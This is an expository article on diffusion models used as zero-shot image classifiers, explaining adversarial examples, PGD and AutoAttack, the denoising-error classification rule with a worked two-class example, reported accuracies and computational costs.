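# Diffusion models as image classifiers and their resistance to adversarial attack

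## Adversarial examples, generative classifiers and diffusion models

A diffusion model is a neural network trained to remove noise from images. Such models are mostly used to generate images, but they can also classify them. A diffusion classifier adds noise to an image, runs the network once for each candidate label, and picks the label under which the network removes the noise with the smallest error. Since 2023, several research groups have reported that diffusion classifiers withstand adversarial attacks (small changes to an image, computed to cause a wrong label) better than ordinary classifiers do, despite not being trained on attacks. This claim is surprising, and many earlier defences looked strong until researchers tested them properly.

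### Small changes that alter the label

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. They found such a change for every image they tried. AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled a whole set of their altered photographs "ostrich", though a person could hardly tell them from the originals.

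Random noise does far less harm than adversarial perturbations, even when the noise is much larger, so the direction of a change matters much more than its size. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits almost unreadable, but about half were still classified correctly. Perturbations chosen against a particular network, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced that network's accuracy to zero.

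*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses simple arithmetic to explain how tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier. Suppose a classifier's output for some class is a weighted sum of the $n$ numbers that make up the image, with weights of average magnitude $m$. If an attacker raises every number with a positive weight by a tiny amount $a$ and lowers every number with a negative weight by the same amount, the sum rises by $a \cdot m \cdot n$. The total effect grows with the size of the image, even though no single number moves by more than $a$. Random shifts mostly cancel out. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for this to work. As evidence, they reported that a single step along the sign of the gradient made one of their MNIST networks misclassify 89.4% of the test digits.

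### What the attacker may do

Any classifier will fail if the attacker can change the image without limit, so a claim of robustness is meaningful only for a given threat model, which is the set of changes the attacker may make. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, the image $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example if the change $\delta$ is in this set and the classifier gives $x+\delta$ a label other than $y$.

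Most papers use one of two permitted sets, usually with images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, for a total of 3,072 numbers, scaled here to run from 0 to 1.

- Under the ℓ∞ threat model at 8/255, the attacker may change every one of the 3,072 numbers, each by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps (about 3% of the range).
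- Under the ℓ2 threat model at 0.5, the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, that is, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Neither set of allowed changes contains the other. Changing every number in the image by the full ℓ∞ allowance produces a change of Euclidean length 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. The ℓ2 limit, however, allows an attacker to change a single number by half its range. In practice the ℓ2 limit of 0.5 is the weaker threat, and defended models score much higher under it, so scores under the two limits are not directly comparable.

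These budgets became the common standard through RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, describe them as small enough that no permitted change should alter the true label. They also concede that resistance to such changes is necessary but far from sufficient for robustness in a wider sense. A classifier that withstands changes of up to 8/255 may still fail on a rotated or recoloured image.

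The usual assumption about knowledge is "white-box": the attacker knows the classifier completely, including its weights, and can compute gradients through it.

### Projected gradient descent

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard white-box attack. In the ℓ∞ case, PGD works as follows:

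1. Start from the image, or from a random point inside the permitted box around it.
2. Compute the loss, a number that is large when the classifier does badly on the true label. The common choice is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to that label.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Its sign tells the attacker, for each of the 3,072 numbers, whether raising or lowering it makes the classifier do worse.
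4. Move every number by a small fixed step in that direction.
5. Clip any number that has strayed more than 8/255 from its original value back to the limit. This is the "projection".
6. Repeat from step 2.

In symbols, with step size $\alpha$, loss $L$ and $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y)\right).$$

For the ℓ2 case, the attacker steps along the gradient itself and shrinks the total change whenever its length exceeds 0.5. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a step size of 2/255 and took 20 steps in their hardest test.

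A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test images on which *no* permitted change causes an error. Computing it exactly is intractable (NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues note). The term is also used for the share of images that the classifier still gets right after a particular attack, which is only an upper bound on the exact value. An adversarial example found by PGD proves that the classifier is not robust on that image, but PGD can fail to find one that exists. Mathematical certificates give lower bounds, which are often far below the exact value.

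*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) shows that a weak attack can make a classifier look far more robust than it is. When a classifier is almost certain of its answer, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks towards zero, and ordinary computer arithmetic rounds it to exactly zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. One published CIFAR-10 defence with a clean accuracy of 81.3% kept 79.67% under the paper's cross-entropy attack, but only 40.22% under its full set of attacks. Dividing the network's outputs by a constant, which does not change its decisions, restored the gradients.

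Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One of these uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that does not change when the outputs are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two classes. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published papers. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the paper had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than ten percentage points.

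AutoAttack alone cannot establish how robust a diffusion classifier is. Diffusion classifiers draw random noise for every prediction, and some also run an optimisation loop while classifying. RobustBench excludes classifiers with either feature because these features can defeat gradient attacks without making the classifier more robust. Croce and colleagues knew of no standard test that works reliably on such classifiers.

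### Adversarial training

The defence that has held up best is to train on attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues already mixed one-step adversarial examples into training, and the error of their MNIST network on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The gain did not carry over to stronger attacks: Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on one-step examples with large budgets had no resistance to PGD. They put PGD inside the training loop instead. For each batch of images the attack looks for the change that raises the loss most, and the training step then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the changed images:

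$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \text{ permitted}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

Their CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. The same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2% on clean images, so training for robustness lowered clean accuracy by about eight points. AutoAttack later reduced the measured robust accuracy to 44.04%, a small correction by the standards of this field.

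Robustness has improved steadily since then, with some loss of accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models that RobustBench lists for the 8/255 threat model. On average, they classify 87.49% of clean images correctly and 53.44% under AutoAttack. The most robust model reaches 93.6% and 75.28%, while the best undefended model reaches 99.5% on clean images. Even the most robust model therefore misclassifies about a quarter of the test images when an attacker can change each colour value by up to about 3% of its range.

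Another criticism of adversarial training is that a network trained against one threat model tends to do poorly against others. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) makes this criticism, attributes the problem to the kind of classifier used, and proposes using a diffusion model as the classifier instead.

### Discriminative and generative classifiers

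Nearly all the networks above are discriminative classifiers, which compute the probability of each label directly from an image $x$, $p(y\mid x)$. Training fits this function to the images in the training set but puts little constraint on its values for other inputs, including those an attacker constructs.

A generative classifier goes the other way round. It models what the images of each class look like, $p(x\mid y)$, and obtains the label through Bayes' rule:

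$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{p(x\mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(x\mid y')\,p(y')}.$$

If all classes are equally common, as they are in CIFAR-10, a generative classifier picks the class under which the image is most probable. A discriminative classifier can tell cats from dogs by any feature that separates them in the training set, while a generative one has to account for the whole image, including the background.

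Generative classification is a much harder modelling problem than discriminative classification, and the extra difficulty has usually not brought better accuracy. In *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Ng and Jordan (2001) compared logistic regression, a discriminative method, with naive Bayes, a simple generative one. Logistic regression had the lower error with unlimited data, but naive Bayes could get close to its own unlimited-data error with far fewer examples.

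Adversarial examples may lie outside the thin region of image space that real images occupy. If so, a generative classifier might be more robust than a discriminative one, because its model of that region provides information about adversarial examples that a discriminative classifier lacks. *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018) tested this idea with classifiers built from deep generative models and reported that they were more robust than discriminative networks.

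Some generative classifiers have failed under attack. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a kind of Boltzmann machine that misclassified only 0.88% of clean MNIST digits but 97.5% of attacked ones. They concluded that being generative is not enough by itself to make a model resistant. JEM, a later joint energy-based model, uses one network to model images and labels together. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 47.6%, slightly higher than that of Mądry and colleagues' network, but Croce and Hein measured 9.92%. These failures leave open the possibility that a better generative model, such as a diffusion model, would resist attack.

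### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns from a corruption process that anyone can run. Take a clean image $x$, draw an array $\varepsilon$ of independent standard Gaussian numbers of the same shape, and add it at strength $\sigma$:

$$x_\sigma = x + \sigma\varepsilon.$$

At a small $\sigma$ the picture looks grainy. At a large one it is indistinguishable from pure noise. (Many papers also shrink the image as they add the noise, which is the same process up to a change of scale.)

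During training, the network receives the noisy image $x_\sigma$ and the noise level $\sigma$, and its weights are adjusted to reduce the squared distance between its output and the clean image. Such a network is called a denoiser. Some groups train the network to predict the noise $\varepsilon$ instead. This makes little difference, because the predicted noise $\hat\varepsilon$ gives the predicted clean image $\hat x = x_\sigma - \sigma\hat\varepsilon$, and vice versa. The squared error on the image is then $\sigma^2$ times the squared error on the noise. To generate a new image, one starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly at falling noise levels, often for hundreds of steps.

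The network can also take an input, $y$, that describes the picture. Chen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *An Overview of Diffusion Models*, explain how this works for class labels and for text. During training, each noisy image comes with a label or caption, which the network learns to use when denoising. Given the same heavily noised photograph, its prediction leans towards ships if the label is "ship" and towards frogs if the label is "frog". Replacing the label with a blank gives an unconditional model, which describes images in general.

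Two facts connect denoising to probability. The best possible denoiser $D$ returns the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by how likely each is. The step from the noisy image to that average, divided by $\sigma^2$, equals the score, the gradient of the log probability density of the noised images:

$$\nabla \log p_\sigma(x_\sigma) = \frac{D(x_\sigma) - x_\sigma}{\sigma^2}.$$

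So a good denoiser contains, for any input, the direction in which images become more probable.

The other fact concerns the denoising error itself. Averaged over noise draws and noise levels, with suitable weights $w_\sigma$, it bounds the log-likelihood of the clean image under a given label:

$$\log p_\theta(x\mid y) \;\ge\; C - \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon,\sigma}\left[w_\sigma\,\|\hat\varepsilon_\theta(x_\sigma,\sigma,y)-\varepsilon\|^2\right],$$

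where $C$ is a constant that Chen, Dong and their co-authors treat as negligible. The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. A low denoising error under the label "ship" guarantees that the model gives the image a fairly high probability as a ship. A high error guarantees nothing, since the true log-likelihood could lie well above the bound.

Although this training includes no classification task, the denoising error for each label $y$ gives a computable substitute for $p(x\mid y)$, which Bayes' rule needs to classify an image. Can the denoiser therefore serve as the classifier, and if so, is that classifier hard to fool?

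## How denoising errors become a class prediction

A diffusion model that takes a label as input can classify images without further training. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues) and *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Clark and Jaini) both showed this in March 2023. Later work has mostly kept their classification rule. According to the survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026), the rule's main assumption is that the network predicts the added noise more accurately when it receives the correct label.

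The correct label should give a lower denoising error than a wrong one. The best denoiser averages over possible clean images, and the correct label narrows that set, which moves the prediction closer to the true image, while a wrong label moves it further away.

### The procedure

To classify an image $x$, a diffusion classifier works as follows:

1. Draw a noise level $\sigma$ and an array $\varepsilon$ of Gaussian noise, and form the noisy image $x_\sigma = x + \sigma\varepsilon$.
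2. Run the network on $x_\sigma$ once for each candidate label $y$. Each run gives a predicted noise $\hat\varepsilon_y$.
3. For each label, compute the squared distance between $\hat\varepsilon_y$ and $\varepsilon$, and multiply it by a weight $w_\sigma$ that depends only on the noise level.
4. Repeat the first three steps for many noise levels and noise draws.
5. Average the weighted errors separately for each label, and choose the label with the smallest average.

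On CIFAR-10, each squared distance is a sum over 3,072 numbers, and each noisy image needs ten runs of the network, one per label. Both 2023 papers compare all labels on the same noisy images, which greatly reduces the number of runs needed.

Text-to-image models take captions instead of class labels, so Clark and Jaini turned each label into a caption such as "A photo of a frog". Some models, including Stable Diffusion, first compress the image with a separate network and add noise to the compressed version. For these models, $x$ is the compressed image, and the errors measure how well the diffusion model restores it.

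### From Bayes' rule to a formula

Let $L_y$ be the average weighted error for label $y$, the quantity that step 5 compares. The evidence lower bound guarantees that $\log p(x\mid y)$ is at least $C - L_y$, where $C$ does not depend on the label. Let $g_y$ be the gap between the two:

$$\log p(x\mid y) = C - L_y + g_y, \qquad g_y \ge 0.$$

Suppose that all labels are equally common. When these expressions go into Bayes' rule, the equal priors and the factor $e^C$ appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel:

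$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{-L_y+g_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{-L_{y'}+g_{y'}}}.$$

If the gap is the same for every label, it cancels too, which leaves

$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{-L_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{-L_{y'}}}.$$

This is the softmax function applied to the numbers $-L_y$, which are called logits. The label with the smallest error gets the largest probability, so the classifier can choose a label just by comparing the errors.

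The assumption of equal priors is easy to drop. Chen and colleagues derive the same formula in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* and note that one can add $\log p(y)$ to each logit, estimating $p(y)$ from the training data. Clark and Jaini kept the priors equal because they had no labelled data to estimate them from.

The more serious assumption is that the gap shrinks to zero for every label, which the theorem of Chen and colleagues requires. The derivation shows that equal gaps are enough, and the chosen label is still right if the gaps differ by less than the errors do. But the denoising errors give no information about the size of the gaps. If the gap is large for the correct label and small for a wrong one, the classifier can choose the wrong label even though the model's density favours the correct one. Chen and colleagues accept that some gap is inevitable and justify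 the approximation by how well it works in their experiments.

Even with no gap at all, the formula gives probabilities under the model's density, which may differ from the true density of images.

### Noise errors, image errors and weights

A classifier can compare errors in predicting the noise or errors in predicting the clean image. The image error is the noise error multiplied by $\sigma$, or by $\sigma^2$ if the errors are squared. At a single noise level this factor is the same for every label, so both kinds of error give the same prediction. The factor matters when errors from different noise levels are added. Weighting squared noise errors equally is equivalent to weighting squared image errors by $1/\sigma^2$, so a classifier that averages image errors with equal weights can choose a different label from one that averages noise errors.

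The evidence lower bound fixes one particular set of weights. Write $\gamma = 1/\sigma^2$ for the signal-to-noise ratio. With infinitely many closely spaced noise levels, the log-odds of label $a$ over label $b$ (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) are half the difference in image error, integrated over $\gamma$:

$$\log\frac{p(a\mid x)}{p(b\mid x)} = \frac12\int_0^\infty \left(\mathbb{E}\|\hat x_b - x\|^2 - \mathbb{E}\|\hat x_a - x\|^2\right)d\gamma.$$

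The integral is computed as a sum over a finite list of noise levels. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) weights the image error at level $\sigma_t$ by $w_t = (\sigma_{t+1}-\sigma_t)/\sigma_{t+1}^3$. This is the same integral cut into steps, because a small increase $d\sigma$ in the noise level lowers $\gamma$ by $2\,d\sigma/\sigma^3$, and the factor of one half cancels the 2. For noise errors the weight becomes $d\sigma/\sigma$, so every doubling of the noise level gets the same total weight, whether from 0.01 to 0.02 or from 10 to 20.

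### A worked example

Suppose an "image" is a single number and there are two equally common classes. Both are normally distributed with standard deviation 0.5, one with mean −1 and the other with mean +1. The input to classify is 0.2.

For a class with mean $\mu$, the best denoiser returns a weighted average of $\mu$ and the noisy input:

$$\hat x_\mu = \frac{\sigma^2\mu + 0.25\,x_\sigma}{\sigma^2 + 0.25}.$$

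At $\sigma = 0.5$ the two weights are equal, so the prediction lies halfway between the class mean and the noisy input. Under the label −1, the prediction is −0.4 on average, which misses the true value of 0.2 by 0.6. Under the label +1, it is 0.6 on average, a miss of 0.4. The random noise adds 0.0625 to the expected squared error in both cases. The expected errors are therefore

- $0.6^2 + 0.0625 = 0.4225$ for the class at −1, and
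- $0.4^2 + 0.0625 = 0.2225$ for the class at +1.

The class at +1 has the smaller error, so it wins at this noise level. To find its probability, one needs the difference at every level. Repeating the calculation for a general $\sigma$ gives a difference of $0.8/(1+\gamma/4)^2$, which equals 0.2 at $\gamma = 4$, as it should. Half of it, integrated over $\gamma$, is

$$\frac12\int_0^\infty \frac{0.8}{(1+\gamma/4)^2}\,d\gamma = 0.4 \times 4 = 1.6.$$

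Log-odds of 1.6 correspond to a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1.6}) = 0.83$ for the class at +1.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer without any denoising. The input lies 1.2 from one mean and 0.8 from the other, so the log-odds are $(1.2^2 - 0.8^2)/(2\times 0.25) = 1.6$. The two answers agree exactly because the denoiser is perfect and the integral covers every noise level, so the bound equals the likelihood.

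The prior can change the prediction. If only one example in ten came from the class at +1, adding the logarithms of the priors would lower the log-odds to −0.6, and the classifier would predict the class at −1.

The example also shows the effect of the weights. The table gives the expected error under −1 minus the expected error under +1.

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Difference in image error | Difference in noise error |
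|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.00008 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.03 |

An unweighted average of image errors would depend mostly on very noisy inputs. The noise errors differ most at $\sigma = 0.5$, where the added noise is as large as the spread within each class. With little noise, the label hardly changes the denoiser's prediction. With a lot of noise, the two predictions differ, but the difference is small compared with the noise.

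Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with real photographs. When they classified pet breeds using a single noise level, accuracy was highest near the middle of the model's 1,000 levels. But as the number of samples grew, spreading them evenly over all the levels gave better accuracy than concentrating them near the middle.

### Weights chosen for accuracy

With a perfect denoiser, the weights of the bound are the right ones. With a trained network, other weights often classify better.

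Li and colleagues compared ways of weighting the noise errors in DiT, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes of photographs. At a resolution of 256 × 256 pixels, equal weights gave 77.5% accuracy and the exact bound's weights gave 71.6%. At 512 × 512, the figures were 79.1% and 74.0%. DiT's noise predictor was trained with equal weights, and Li and colleagues found that departing from the training weights lowered accuracy.

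Clark and Jaini got a different ranking on Caltech101, a set of photographs of about 100 kinds of object. With Imagen, Google's text-to-image model, equal weights on the noise errors gave 56.1% accuracy and the weights of the bound gave 62.0%. A hand-made weighting that multiplies the image error by $e^{-7t}$ (the paper's appendix has $e^{-6t}$), where $t$ runs from 0 for a clean image to 1 for pure noise, gave 68.9%. Weights fitted to labelled images reached 70.2%. The choice made little difference for Stable Diffusion, where all four results were between 71.4% and 73.1%.

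Imagen is sensitive to the choice of weighting, which Clark and Jaini attribute to its poor classification at the lowest noise levels. Both the bound and equal noise weights give these levels more influence than the hand-made weighting does. At these levels, the label makes so little difference that a real network's small prediction errors can outweigh it. The worked example avoids this problem because its denoiser is perfect.

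These results matter for explaining robustness because the most accurate classifier is often not the one that follows the likelihood bound most closely. However, Clark and Jaini point out that a weighting still corresponds to a likelihood bound if it changes in only one direction as the noise grows, though the bound is then for altered versions of the images.

### Confidence and temperature

Dividing all logits by the same positive number, called a temperature, changes the class probabilities but not their order, so the classifier chooses the same label. A high temperature pushes the probabilities towards equality. In the worked example, dividing the log-odds of 1.6 by 10 gives 0.16, and the probability of the class at +1 falls from 0.83 to 0.54.

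The certification paper by Chen, Dong and their co-authors divides the logits by $D \times T$, where $D$ is the number of values in the image and $T$ the number of noise levels. If the bounds for two labels differed by 300, one label would be practically certain without this division. Dividing by $D$, which is 3,072 on CIFAR-10, reduces the difference to about 0.1, and the probabilities become 52% and 48%. Dividing by $T$ as well brings them closer still. The result is the probability in Bayes' rule raised to the power $1/(DT)$ and rescaled so that the classes sum to one, although the paper presents it as an approximation to the probability itself.

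Li and colleagues' formula changes the scale in a similar way, because it averages the errors over the noise levels and drops the weights, whereas the bound adds up the weighted errors. A confidence of 52% from any of these classifiers may therefore reflect the chosen scale more than real uncertainty about the label.

The scale also matters for attacks that use the probabilities, because near-certain outputs can make gradients vanish, as Croce and Hein found in ordinary networks.

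One can fit the temperature to labelled images so that, say, predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Clark and Jaini tried this with Imagen on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, but the confidences were unreliable because the error estimates were too noisy. Their classifier drops a label once it is clearly a worse fit than another, so difficult images take more runs of the network. Confidences computed from the number of runs worked better and were fairly accurate.

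### The first results, from 2023

Both 2023 papers studied what image generators have learned about images, and neither tested adversarial attacks. They focused on zero-shot classification, in which the classifier receives the class names but no labelled examples from the dataset. The usual tool for this task is CLIP, a discriminative model trained to match images with captions.

Li and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 2.0 on eight datasets, using 2,000 images for ImageNet. Clark and Jaini tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the smallest network in Imagen, which works on 64 × 64 pixel images. They used 13 datasets, with 4,096 images from each. The table gives accuracy in percent on the five datasets that both groups used. The first two columns of results come from Li and colleagues, and the other three come from Clark and Jaini.

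| Dataset | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Imagen | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.5 | 97.3 | 72.1 | 96.6 | 94.7 |
| STL-10 | 95.4 | 98.3 | 92.8 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| ImageNet | 61.4 | 76.8 | 61.9 | 62.7 | 75.1 |
| Oxford Pets | 87.3 | 94.6 | 72.5 | 66.5 | 89.9 |
| Food-101 | 77.7 | 92.7 | 71.6 | 68.4 | 93.3 |

Imagen beat CLIP on CIFAR-10, but the strongest CLIP models were well ahead on ImageNet and Food-101. These are not controlled comparisons, because the models differ in size, training data and input resolution. Stable Diffusion's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 61.9% to 15.5% when Clark and Jaini first shrank the photographs to 32 × 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 images are the same size, which probably explains much of Stable Diffusion's weak score on that dataset.

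With Stable Diffusion, Li and colleagues score higher than Clark and Jaini on four of the five datasets in the table. Clark and Jaini nevertheless describe Li and colleagues' results as slightly worse than their own and attribute this to the lack of a tuned weighting. The two groups used different versions of the model, so the comparison cannot show which weighting is better. Li and colleagues also chose between squared and absolute errors for each dataset, which fits poorly with their description of the method as free of tuning. The likelihood derivation covers only squared errors.

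Classifying images by a diffusion model's denoising errors is far more accurate than using the same model to generate training data for a classifier. Li and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on images generated by Stable Diffusion. It reached 35.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 18.9% on ImageNet, compared with 88.5% and 61.4% for the denoising errors.

A network can denoise well but classify poorly, because its denoising error is useful for classification only if its prediction depends on the label. Clark and Jaini tested this with one of the networks that Imagen uses to enlarge its 64 × 64 images, and it reached only 16.1% accuracy on ImageNet. These networks receive the small image as an extra input, so they can remove the noise well whatever the caption is.

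Li and colleagues' fairest test used DiT, which was trained on the same ImageNet photographs as the ordinary classifiers they compared it with. At its higher resolution, DiT classified 79.1% of 10,000 validation images correctly. ResNet-101, a standard convolutional network, scored 77.7%, and the best discriminative model tested, a vision transformer called ViT-B/16, scored 81.2%. DiT's training images were altered only by horizontal flipping, whereas ordinary classifiers usually need heavier alterations to avoid overfitting.

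Both papers also found some resistance to unusual images. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs selected because an ordinary network misclassified them, DiT classified 30.2% correctly and ViT-B/16 20.8%. DiT had no such advantage on two other collections of unfamiliar photographs. Clark and Jaini used images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Imagen identified the shape in 84.4% of cases and CLIP in 51.6%. None of these images were computed to fool the diffusion classifier, so the results don't measure its resistance to an attacker.

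### Accuracy in recent work

In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen and colleagues measured 93.55% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, the dataset used for most of the robustness tests. They tested an existing class-conditional model on 512 images, so the sampling error is about two percentage points either way. Their result is close to the 93.6% clean accuracy of the most robust adversarially trained network on RobustBench, but about six points below the best undefended classifiers.

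For larger photographs, *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (Chen, Inouye and Gao, 2025) compares classifiers on 100 of the ImageNet classes. A diffusion classifier built on DiT reached 90.30% accuracy, compared with 88.44% for ResNet-18 (a small convolutional network), 92.14% for ResNet-101 and 94.20% for ViT-B/16. These scores are higher than those of 2023 because choosing among 100 classes is easier than among 1,000. The diffusion classifier trails ViT-B/16 by about four points, roughly as DiT did at the same resolution in 2023.

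Newer image generators are not always better classifiers. The same paper tested MeanFlow, a model designed to generate images in very few steps. With 25 noisy samples per class, MeanFlow reached 50.30% accuracy and DiT reached 86.32%. The paper tentatively attributes the gap to MeanFlow's training method, which may add noise to the error estimates and hide the effect of the label. *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification* (2026) compares several generative classifiers on ImageNet and also finds that better image quality does not necessarily bring higher accuracy. It measures quality with FID, a standard score for how closely generated images resemble real ones. It suggests this happens because, among good generators, FID mostly reflects fine visual detail, which has little to do with the class.

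Fine-tuning has brought small gains. *Self-Improving Diffusion Classifiers with Minority Preference Optimization* (2026) trains Stable Diffusion to better represent unusual kinds of images, using captions but no additional photographs. The accuracy of version 2.0 rose by about 2% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and by 1.2% on a small version of ImageNet. It fell slightly on ordinary CIFAR-10 and also fell on two datasets whose photographs often contain several objects.

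The method itself is weak on scenes with several objects because the denoising error adds up mistakes over the whole image, so a large object or a background can outweigh the object that the label names. Clark and Jaini had already noticed that Imagen, when used to classify the colour of one object, often chose the colour of a larger one nearby. Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, studied the problem systematically by comparing Stable Diffusion 2 with an OpenCLIP model that uses the same text encoder. Altering the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs reduced the diffusion classifier's accuracy far more than OpenCLIP's. The diffusion classifier also relied more on object size and on word order in the caption.

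The diffusion classifier was also worse than OpenCLIP at recognising several simple properties of single objects. It identified the natural colours of fruit in 77.6% of cases, against 95.8%, and materials or textures in 36.6%, against 64.4%. But it was better at matching a property to the right object when there were two. Fathi and colleagues used only 50 noise levels and did not try to maximise accuracy, so the absolute scores probably understate how accurate the method can be.

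## What the computation costs and how it is reduced

A diffusion classifier runs its network once for every combination of class, noise level and noise draw. Each run is one function evaluation, the usual measure of computation. With 10 classes, 100 noise levels and one draw per level, a CIFAR-10 image takes 10 × 100 × 1 = 1,000 function evaluations. An ImageNet image, with 1,000 classes and the same noise settings, takes 100,000, compared with one for an ordinary classifier.

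In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen and colleagues timed several defences on CIFAR-10 with one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. Their full defence adjusts the image in five small steps before the diffusion classifier labels it. They also built a "multi-head" network that predicts the noise for all ten classes in one run. DiffPure, an earlier defence, adds noise to the image, removes it with a diffusion model, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. In the table, $T$ is the number of noise levels.

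| Defence | Function evaluations | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained network | 1 | 0.01 |
| DiffPure | 101 | 0.60 |
| Plain diffusion classifier | 10T | 9.76 |
| Full defence, ordinary diffusion network | 5 + 10T | 9.86 |
| Full defence, multi-head network | 5 + T | 1.43 |

The plain diffusion classifier is roughly a thousand times slower than the adversarially trained network. Even with the multi-head network, the full defence is about 140 times slower.

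Classification takes much longer with larger images and more classes. Li and colleagues needed 18 seconds to classify one pet photograph on the same type of card. One ImageNet photograph took about 1,000 seconds with Stable Diffusion at 512 × 512 pixels, even though they discarded unlikely classes early. At that rate, the 2,000 ImageNet photographs in their test would take 23 days to classify one at a time. An attack repeats the computation at every step, so Chen and colleagues measured robustness on only 512 CIFAR-10 images.

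### Random error and shared noise

The classifier compares average denoising errors, which it must estimate from a limited number of noise draws. Li and colleagues report that even thousands of draws cannot separate the classes reliably if each class gets its own noise.

The two-class example from the previous section, with class means −1 and +1 and an input of 0.2, shows why. We can add 100 numbers to the "image" that are unrelated to the class. Each has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 in both classes, and is 0 in the input. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the expected errors for the two classes still differ by 0.2.

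For each extra number, the best denoiser returns $0.25\varepsilon$, half the noisy value. The squared error is $0.0625\varepsilon^2$ under either label, with a variance of about 0.0078. Over 100 numbers, the variances add up to 0.78 for each class.

If the two classes get separate noise, both of these variances enter the difference, along with about 0.15 from the informative number. The total is 1.71, so the difference has a standard deviation of about 1.31 per draw, more than six times its expected value. Averaging over $n$ draws divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt n$. To bring the expected difference two standard deviations from zero, the classifier needs

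$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 1.31}{0.2}\right)^2 \approx 171 \text{ draws.}$$

If both classes get the same noise, the errors on the 100 extra numbers are identical and cancel. The difference is then $0.2 - 0.5\varepsilon$, which has a standard deviation of 0.5, so 25 draws are enough. The advantage of sharing noise grows with the size of the image. If the example had 3,072 numbers, as a CIFAR-10 image does, and 3,071 of them were uninformative, separate noise would need about 4,800 draws, while shared noise would still need only 25.

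In a real network the cancellation is incomplete, because the label slightly changes the prediction everywhere. Li and colleagues tested it on a photograph of a Great Pyrenees, a large white dog, by comparing the correct label with "Samoyed", a similar breed. The error under either label varied widely between noise draws, but the difference between the two errors was much steadier. Sharing the noise adds no computation, since the classifier reuses each noisy image for every label.

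A separate idea, reusing the same noise at different noise levels, did not reduce the variance of the difference between two classes when Chen and colleagues tried it in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*. In the example, a positive $\varepsilon$ lowers the difference at every noise level, so one shared draw would shift all the levels in the same direction, whereas the effects of independent draws would partly cancel out.

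### Fixed noise levels, and fewer of them

Drawing the noise levels at random adds more variance, because the errors differ so much between levels. In the example, the difference in image error was 10,000 times as large at $\sigma = 5$ as at $\sigma = 0.05$, so an average over a few random levels would depend heavily on which ones were drawn. Chen and colleagues removed this variance by going through a fixed list of levels. They found that one noise draw per level was enough, which reduces the number of network evaluations to the number of classes times the number of levels.

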